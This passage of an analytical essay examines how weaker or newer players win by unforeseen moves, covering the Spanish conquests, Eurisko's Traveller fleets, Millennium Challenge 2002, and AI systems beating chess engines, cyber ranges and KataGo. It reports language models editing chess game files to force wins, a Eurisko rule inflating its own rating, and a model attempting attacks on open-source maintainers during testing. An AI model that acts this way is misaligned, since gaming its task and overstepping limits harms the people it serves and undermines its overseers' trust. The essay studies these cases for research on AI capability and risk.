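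### Defenders who had time to learn

The Mexica adapted quickly. They made longer spears to fight horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They could not use a cannon they had captured, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it. In Peru, according to Dyck, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco.

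In both empires, the defenders learned these lessons after the Spaniards had found powerful allies and a secure base. The first surprise did not end either war, but it left the defenders less time and territory to use what they had learned. Pizarro knew well how Tenochtitlan had fallen eleven years before Cajamarca, but no news of it seems to have reached the Incas, so they could not learn from it.

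The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time to adapt to Spanish warfare than the Aztecs and Incas did. In 1553 they destroyed a Spanish force at Tucapel and killed its commander, Pedro de Valdivia, the governor of Chile. Their leader, Lautaro, had worked as Valdivia's groom and had seen how the Spaniards fought and how soon their horses tired. The Mapuche later bred horses and formed their own cavalry. In a rising that began in 1598, they killed another governor and drove the Spaniards from their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile conquered them in the 1880s.

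Besides learning, they had the advantage of having no single ruler for the Spaniards to capture. Their land also offered less treasure than Mexico or Peru, so Spain had less reason to keep paying for the war. Still, horses, which had been among the Spaniards' greatest assets in 1519, were helping their opponents within a few decades.

An informant who knows the attacker can speed up this kind of learning. *Mexico*, a history of the country, describes Gonzalo Guerrero, a Spaniard who married a Maya woman and led the Maya of Chetumal in war for two decades. Lautaro also came from the Spanish camp, but he was returning to his own people.

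### Knowledge rather than intelligence

None of this suggests that Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they fought. Townsend, following the scientist Jared Diamond, traces the gap in technology to farming. Parts of Eurasia had wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that were worth farming full-time from early on. Mexicans needed thousands of years to breed useful maize from a wild grass with tiny seeds, so settled life, and the inventions that came with it, started later. Townsend also finds no good evidence that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Mexica accounts of the war focus on iron, guns and horses, which they had good reason to fear.

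The Spaniards' advantage came from what they had seen and heard about, including ransomed kings, earlier conquests and an ocean crossing that their opponents could not make. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small force can benefit from breaking customs and taking actions its opponents have not considered, at least when it gains large allied forces. They are evidence about intelligence only if a smarter side can work out by reasoning what the Spaniards had learned from centuries of war and trade.

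An AI trained on human writing would know about Cajamarca, but so would the people it faced. Neither would start with the one-sided knowledge Pizarro had. To gain a similar advantage, the AI would need to find actions that nobody had written down.

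## Two war games won by moves the organisers had not foreseen

In July 1981, players of Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game, met in San Mateo, California, to see who could build the best war fleet for a trillion imaginary credits. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had never played before, but he won with a fleet he had designed with the help of his program Eurisko, which searched the game for actions that nobody had written down. In 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy in an American military exercise, sank much of the US fleet in about ten minutes. The organisers of both games responded by changing the rules.

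### How Eurisko searched

The Traveller tournament had more than a hundred pages of rules. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), a designer set about 50 features of each ship, such as its armour, engines and weapons. Most features had around ten possible values, so there were roughly 10^50 ways to build a single ship, too many for any computer to check. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko made random changes to the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It then wrote several general rules that could explain the result, such as "smaller ships are better", and checked them against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one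 of the rules and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules guided later changes, making the search less random. If the fleets beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, Eurisko kept all the ideas involved at a lower rating and tried a very different design.

One of Eurisko's most general rules was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme, but not at it. Its 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile launchers. Almost all the other players brought about twenty large, lightly armoured ships with giant guns, the kind of fleet the game's designers had calculated was the best possible.

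In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Lenat's ships and 5 of his opponent's. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and his opponent had one. *Eurisko and TCS*, by a Traveller player named Pete, attributes this to Lanchester's law. Under this law, if every ship can fire at any enemy, a fleet's strength is the killing power of one ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. Judging by the first exchange, each of the opponent's large ships was about 14 times as deadly as one of Lenat's. But Lenat had 4.8 times as many ships, which gave him an advantage of 4.8 squared, or about 23, more than enough to outweigh the difference in killing power.

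Eurisko also added a tiny ship to the fleet, modelled on a lifeboat that had survived round after round of a simulated battle because it was too agile to hit. In the final, Lenat faced another heavily armoured fleet. He told his opponent that if he began to lose, he would leave only the tiny ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs, and then restart the battle, as many times as necessary. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

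Eurisko also exploited the way the game rounded numbers. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew.

The organisers banned repairs for 1982, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. Lenat returned with a fleet of very fast, unarmoured ships and won again. He did not enter a third time. In Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), he recalls that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he won again.

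### What other records confirm

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victories and Eurisko 40%. About every twelve hours of computing, he read through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone, but nobody tested this by entering a fleet that only one of them had designed. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40% is too generous to Eurisko, because Lenat was trying to promote his software.

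The account of how Eurisko searched comes almost entirely from Lenat, and Johnson's article relies on an interview with him. The evidence about the fleets is better. In February 1982 Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, drafted rule changes, and Lenat kept a copy. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) confirms that "Rocks" armed with missiles had won in 1981. This matches the listing that collins355 posted in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, in which the hulls of the 75 main ships are asteroids. Housman also proposed ending repairs and giving every shot some chance of hitting.

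The draft makes Lenat's story less remarkable. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for 1982 came out only a week or so before the tournament, but he had a list of likely changes five months earlier. Housman also never mentions Lenat or Eurisko, and describes exploiting the loopholes as common practice. He complains, for example, that designers were buying weapons just to absorb damage. The 1981 runner-up had a similar though less extreme fleet, apparently designed without Eurisko.

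Much less is known about the second victory. Neither Pete nor the hobbyist who wrote *Note to Self* (2025) could find the design of the 1982 fleet.

Lenat never released Eurisko's code and later said he had no copy. After his death in 2023, a programmer found the code in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, as White_Flame (2023) recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer soon had it running on a simulated 1980s machine. According to the forum post *Eurisko lives*, the people restoring it promised to release the Traveller part later. Researchers could then test whether Eurisko arrives at similar fleets without Lenat's daily corrections.

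### The attack in the Gulf

Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as a test of "rapid decisive operations", a plan for winning wars quickly by combining better information with precise attacks. The fullest history is Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), for which he interviewed most of the senior officers. The exercise was set in 2007 and combined computer simulations with real troops. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded the American side, Blue, with a staff of 350. Van Riper played Red, a country resembling Iran or Iraq, with 90 people. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

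Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept phone calls and radio messages. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the report he wrote as the exercise was ending, he explains that couriers carried his most sensitive orders and control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. He also chose commanders who knew one another well enough to act without detailed instructions.

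When Blue sent an ultimatum that Red could not accept, Van Riper struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The number of weapons arriving at once overwhelmed Blue's defences. Zenko writes that Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. However, OODA Loop's summary of a news report puts the whole fleet at 16 ships.

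Blue had been warned in an intelligence summary of 15 July that Red seemed to be practising how to time missiles from ships and aircraft to reach an important American ship at nearly the same moment. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. So Blue had considered this kind of attack but did not expect Red to choose it. Blue's own database also described the couriers, but the staff who modelled Red's communications still assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main network.

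Kernan had the simulated ships refloated because real paratroopers and marines were available for only 36 hours to practise a landing. The controllers then told Red to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them, and not to fire at the aircraft bringing in the troops. They also refused Van Riper's requests to use chemical weapons. He gave up command after six days.

The scripting continued without him. When Blue lacked the forces to attack four disputed islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. When Blue couldn't find the Red commander, they gave Blue his position each day until a Blue raid killed him at the scheduled time.

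### Whether the exercise was rigged

Senior officers denied that the exercise was rigged. In September 2002 Kernan told reporters that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, and that the force playing the enemy in an experiment is "not unconstrained". According to *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he added that some equipment was available only briefly because the services needed it for real operations. This was a good reason to return the sunk ships to the exercise. Stopping after one battle would have wasted two years of preparation and left thousands of troops with nothing to do.

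It does not justify counting what followed as a success for Blue's methods. The command's final report, as Zenko quotes it, concedes that the controllers limited Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. The same report calls the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful", according to The Spokesman-Review. Kernan was more careful, telling reporters that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. Anderson, who had been on the Red team, and Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that teachers now use the exercise as an example of how not to run a war game.

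Van Riper's success has also been questioned, because the simulation made Blue's ships easier to hit than real ones. The organisers had joined 42 computer models, and afterwards found that Blue's simulated defensive missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper reports this flaw himself, but adds that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience reassessed the damage, ignoring every hit by an air-launched missile, and concluded that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*.

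This reassessment was generous to Blue in assuming that the fleet would have stopped every air-launched missile without using up defences it needed against the other missiles. But it corrected only one flaw in the game. Van Riper doesn't say how long his couriers took to deliver messages. If the controllers treated delivery as instant, Red had communications that were as fast as radio and impossible to intercept.

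The fleet's position may have helped Red too. The exercise skipped seventeen days of the scenario, and when play resumed, Blue's ships were already in the Gulf. An admiral who expected a war might have kept the carrier further from shore. But the skip also hurt Red, because Van Riper had planned to use those days to lay mines and attack the arriving ships.

Many of the simulation's other errors favoured Blue. Over the whole exercise, Blue fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than the navy could have owned, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Red's terrorist attacks on ports and supply bases had almost no effect, because the controllers did not work out the damage. A faulty model can therefore make good moves look ineffective, as well as making bad moves look effective.

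### Exploiting a model and exploiting the world

A move exploits a simulation if it works only because the simulation differs from what it represents, and exploits the world if it relies on something true that the opponent has overlooked. One way to tell them apart is to correct the simulation and see whether the move still works. In Van Riper's case, only one flaw was corrected, and his attack still worked.

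Eurisko's crew trick would fail in a real battle, because no real hit would kill 270 sailors on a ship with 370 but only one on a ship with 101. Lenat admitted that the program had found "unrealistic loopholes" and perhaps little of use to a real navy. It is harder to judge whether its large number of ships would help. Numbers can make up for quality in real battles too, but Housman pointed out that missiles in Traveller, unlike real ones, cost nothing, weighed nothing and never ran out.

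Eurisko also exploited Lenat's scoring system. It rated its rules partly by the ideas they had produced. One new rule found the most valuable ideas and listed itself as their creator, so the rule's rating kept rising although it did nothing useful. Modern AI systems have exploited their test environments in similar ways.

However, parts of the real world are made of written rules, including tax codes, contracts and computer programs. If a bank's software rounds payments in a customer's favour, the customer gets real money. Skill at finding loopholes may therefore be more useful against computers and laws than against ships and soldiers.

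People who run such systems can also change the rules, as the Traveller organisers did. A government can close a tax loophole, and a software company can fix a bug, but the money already lost may be gone for good. Lenat likewise kept his 1981 title. The controllers of Millennium Challenge went further and undid the loss itself, which no one can do in a war. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compares this to a Japanese war game in which the umpires cancelled the sinking of several of their own side's carriers to avoid offending their superiors. That game was meant to prepare for the Battle of Midway, where the Americans sank four Japanese carriers.

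### Naming the winner beforehand

In 1981 an observer who judged skill by experience would have expected Lenat to lose, because he had no experience. To predict his victory, the observer would have had to know that Eurisko could fight thousands of practice battles and that fleet design mattered far more than tactics. Lenat knew both, so he could be more confident than his opponents, but even he had no earlier result to judge by.

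The 1982 tournament was a better test, because Lenat had won the previous one. Each tournament had six knockout rounds, so if luck alone decided the matches, he would have had about one chance in 64 of winning again. A player would need about a 94% chance of winning each match to have an even chance of winning all twelve over the two years. An observer in 1982 could reasonably have made Lenat the favourite without being able to guess that he would replace heavy armour with none.

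This supports the chess forecast in a game with far more options than chess. But it is only one repeat victory, and Traveller did not have an open action space, since every fleet had to obey the rulebook. Eurisko could also simulate battles under almost the same rules as the tournament. In a real war, the smarter side would have to practise on a model that might contain errors it didn't know about.

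The forecast for Millennium Challenge depends on what counts as winning. Blue had more people and better weapons, so a forecast based only on resources would have wrongly picked Blue to win the first battle. Someone who knew the commanders might have done better, since Kernan chose Van Riper partly because he thought him "devious". But Van Riper's record offered little guidance, because in an exercise the year before, the controllers had ruled that Blue destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were.

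Sinking a fleet doesn't decide a war either, as Japan discovered after Pearl Harbor. Blue learned from the first attack and fought off later ones, but by then the controllers were restricting Red, so we can't tell from the exercise whether Van Riper would have found another surprise. Anyone who knew that real troops were waiting to land could have predicted Blue's final victory without knowing anything about either general.

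## Unforeseen moves by AI systems in chess, computer networks and Go

Eurisko relied on regular corrections from Lenat, but newer AI systems have surprised people without that kind of help. Language models facing a much stronger chess engine altered the game's files, and two OpenAI models broke into a test network whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. Programs that play Go badly learned to beat the strongest publicly available Go program. In all three cases the opponent could not adapt during the contest, so the results are weaker evidence about conflicts in which both sides can.

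### Language models against a chess engine

In January and February 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish. They published the results as *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. As Morris (2025) explains in *Sore loser*, the models played black and entered their moves by typing commands into a computer. They could therefore do anything those commands allowed, which included much more than legal chess moves.

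Some models changed the stored position so that Stockfish was far behind and resigned. Others replaced Stockfish or ran a second copy of it to choose their moves. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to get around the rules in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models, but according to BGR they did not try to cheat.

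The wording of the instructions had a large effect. TIME reports that slightly older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke the rules only after prompting. According to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, these two almost never cheated until the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", after which they cheated more than two-thirds of the time. The phrases didn't explain how to get around Stockfish, so the models could evidently already find a way, and the warning made them look for one more often.

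Trying to cheat rarely worked. BGR's figures show that o1-preview lost all 71 games in which it played fairly and won 7 of the 52 (about 13%) in which it cheated. It therefore won about 6% of its 123 games, and no other model won any. These counts imply that it cheated in 42% of games rather than 37%, so the two reports may define an attempt differently.

Several people disputed what the study meant. According to Xataka On, the biologist Carl Bergstrom was among those who responded to the researchers' conclusion that models can recognise rules and deliberately bypass them. A model might also change a file because it takes the instruction to win literally and does not treat the rules of chess as part of its task. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that the design forces a choice between honesty and success, because a model that plays fairly will lose. The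 study therefore shows what models do under that pressure, but provides little evidence of how they behave without it.

These objections concern the models' motives, which matter less here than their ability to find unusual actions. The study is weak evidence of that ability too, because the models did not have to discover much. They broke the rules, as a player would by upsetting the board, but the researchers had let them reach the game with the same commands they used to enter moves. When asked how they would beat an engine, several language models suggested changing the game's program or borrowing moves from another copy of Stockfish. A person with modest computer skills could have thought of the same things.

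Stockfish could not respond to them, because it evaluates whatever position it receives without checking how it arose. A human arbiter with a list of the moves would have noticed immediately and restored the position. The models had this unforeseen action available only because their opponent was a program that processes nothing outside the board.

Access to the files makes the winner hardest to predict when the weaker player cheats successfully in only some games. An observer who predicted a Stockfish win before every game would have been right about 94% of the time against o1-preview, and every time against the others. If o1-preview had still tried to cheat in 42% of its games but succeeded every time it tried, the result would have been close to a coin toss. If it had cheated successfully in every game, it would always have won, and the observer could again have predicted the winner.

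Later models still go beyond their assigned tasks. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* lists OpenAI's o3, released after the first results appeared, among the models that edited the chess game. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at respecting the limits of a task, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that testers saw it attempt attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

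### A network with no planted way in

Models in the chess study had an easy way around the game. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, has since tried to build a computer network with no easy way in, and describes the result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range based on a small, weakly defended company. AISI had deliberately left a weak route in the range for models to find. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

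The newer range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The builders worked out in advance how attackers might try to get in, but they did not plant a route. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether models could discover and use one without help.

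AISI asked three OpenAI models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no instructions on how to do it. The table combines figures from *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
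| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months of construction, which Thesis9 notes is comparing the time to pass a test with the time to build one. Nobody has reported how long skilled human attackers would need.

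Both Astra models did original research, forming hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen such research in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, among other things, devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only the overall aim.

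These actions were unconsidered in a stronger sense than the chess models' tricks, because specialists had looked for ways in and missed the ones that worked. But the mechanisms were not unknown, at least after the runs, because AISI's staff understood the models' work well enough to describe it in a technical report.

### What the network did not include

Zero Energy's network ran automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them during the attacks. The models could make any number of noisy mistakes without anyone reacting. In a typical company, GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra's 43 would have given a security team at least one working shift to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. The test therefore cannot show whether either model would have escaped notice, kept its access or done any damage.

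AISI had also switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to public versions of its models. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on help with risky hacking, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. So an ordinary customer could not easily repeat the experiment. The safeguards would matter much less if the attacker were the AI itself, or someone who had stolen a copy of it.

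A mistake in setting up the network gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold inside. The result is much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside, so AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Real networks also contain mistakes their owners have overlooked, and even a careful team made one here, in a range that experts had reviewed.

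Zorz lists further limits from the technical report. AISI turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it did not work properly inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment, which would give an attacker more to search through but also more flaws to find. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might improve them.

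All twelve runs took place on the same network, so they are not independent victories over defenders. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably beat this network, whose security may have been unusually weak in some respect that suited the model. Results on other targets are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the older Astra on real software and hardware. The model succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14%, 15% and 17%, and also solved no elite challenges.

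AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, according to Thesis9. Someone who knew only that Mythos Preview had beaten a weak network in three attempts out of ten would have had little reason to expect the attacker to succeed.

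Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed against the network in every run and both Astras succeeded in every run, although Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget. Anyone who had seen a few runs could have predicted the rest. This supports the view that a large enough gap in skill determines the result even when nobody can list the possible moves. It was uncertain beforehand how skilled each model was compared with the network's designers, since a new model has no track record.

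### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

Defenders can use the same models. When a company fixes a flaw in its software and its customers install the update, exploiting that flaw is no longer in the attacker's action space. Few defences in ordinary wars remove an action entirely. A soldier guarding a bridge makes it more dangerous to cross, but an attacker can still try.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. It also provided up to $100 million in computing credits. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated the skill of finding a flaw from that of working out how to exploit it, both of which an attacker needs.

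The improvement in exploiting flaws was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

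The most informative case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Its maintainers had reportedly checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems that the earlier tools could not. This suggests that repeated searching can find most of the flaws that current methods can detect, at least in one well-studied program. This result does not rule out flaws that a better model would find, and a company's network combines many programs whose interactions nobody has studied as closely.

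Defenders have to be so thorough because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. The attacker finds each with a probability of one half, and the defender independently finds and fixes 90% of them first. Each flaw then has a 5% chance of being both known to the attacker and still open, so the attacker's chance of having at least one way in is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. That chance falls to 39% if the defender fixes 99% of the flaws, and to about 9% if the attacker also needs two open flaws instead of one.

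This overstates the attacker's advantage if both sides use similar models, because the models will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, a defender who searches first with the same model finds everything the attacker would have found. The defender's head start then matters more than the total number of flaws. But a head start helps little if repairs take months to reach users, since each published repair can show attackers where the flaw was.

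In an experiment by AISI, a model found a mistake in a system's configuration that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data by combining five steps. The search cost less than £150 in computing. The institute's engineers could follow the route, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A defender who had never thought of this route could block it once the model had pointed it out.

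Software makers have been fixing flaws at a record rate. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Experts had seen no matching rise in attacks at the time. But David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

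By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used AI to carry out familiar actions faster and more cheaply against organisations that had neglected basic precautions, and none of the attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. Many relied on inexpensive open models or illegally resold access rather than on the strongest models with their safeguards off. So these real attacks resemble the basic break-ins of the summer tests more than the original research in Zero Energy. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

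### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

The Astra models were very capable attackers, but a far weaker player can also surprise a superhuman one, even in a game with strict rules. Researchers had shown this a few years earlier in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and played much better than any human.

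Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. Each attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When considering a move, it could run that copy to predict KataGo's reply, but it could not inspect KataGo's neural network. Each attacking program started untrained, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

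The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game early. A game of Go finishes when both players pass, and the attacker created positions in which KataGo passed although it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The attacker won 99.9% of its games, and its training used just 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. But it worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon.

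They repeated the training against the repaired version, and a different attack emerged. The new program led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the repaired KataGo when it examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans. The original KataGo lost 72% of the time even when it examined ten million positions per move.

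The attacking programs beat KataGo, and KataGo beat human professionals, but the attacking programs were so bad at Go that ordinary amateurs could beat them. The three kinds of player therefore formed a circle. DeepMind's comparison of games with spinning tops implies that such circles should shrink as players become very strong, but Wang and colleagues found a large one that included a player far above the human level.

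Ratings can't reliably predict results in such a circle. If the attacker's games against amateurs had given it a rating 2,000 points below KataGo's, the Elo formula would have predicted that it would win about 0.001% of its games against KataGo. The formula works only if one number can represent a player's strength against everyone, which isn't the case here.

The attack did not require an open action space. The moves were unexpected, but all were legal and KataGo could have listed them. It misjudged what they would lead to, perhaps because it had trained against itself, and an opponent with the same habits was unlikely to explore such positions. A program found the weakness, but people could easily understand it. A human expert learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

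Finding it took a great deal of practice. The main attacker used up to 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, or roughly 2,000 days of work for one graphics chip of that period. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses and was always available for another game. A weak army cannot fight thousands of practice wars against an exact copy of its enemy, but an attacker can practise this way against software it can download. People could do the same with an AI system if they held a copy of it, though the results would carry over only if the system behaved in the real conflict as it had in practice.

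### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by adding positions from it to the program's training, starting in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. The improved program could defend itself against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it and tested two further defences.

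In one of these, they ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against, but the final version still lost many games to new attackers. The table gives the main results for both kinds of training. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman once it examines about 64 positions per move.

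| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new trick with sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, final attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

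The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in modern language models. The new program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network was probably not the cause of the weakness.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same idea. The ring changed in size and position, and the stones inside it formed different patterns. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against every version in the same way, but KataGo seemed to need to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues concluded that a secure Go program may be possible but would probably need a substantially different design.

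The defences still helped. An attacker that had won 97% of its games won none against a version of KataGo trained to counter it. The newer attackers also did worse when a defended program examined more positions. But finding another attack took much less computing than building the defence. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, and the final attacker of the arms race used 26%.

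KataGo could respond only between matches, when its developer trained a new version. A defender who could adapt during a match might have noticed after a few losses that rings were dangerous, as human players do. But an attacker in a real conflict might not get access to each new version of the defence, and that access allowed the researchers to find the next weakness so easily.

Before the first attack, almost any observer would have wrongly predicted that KataGo would win. Wang and colleagues could have predicted the result because they had already tested their program against a copy of KataGo. After the developer retrained KataGo, that prediction would have been wrong too. After several rounds of attack and repair, the best attackers won 56% and 42% of their games against defended programs that searched deeply, so even someone who had watched the whole contest could not have predicted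 the winner of any one game with much confidence.
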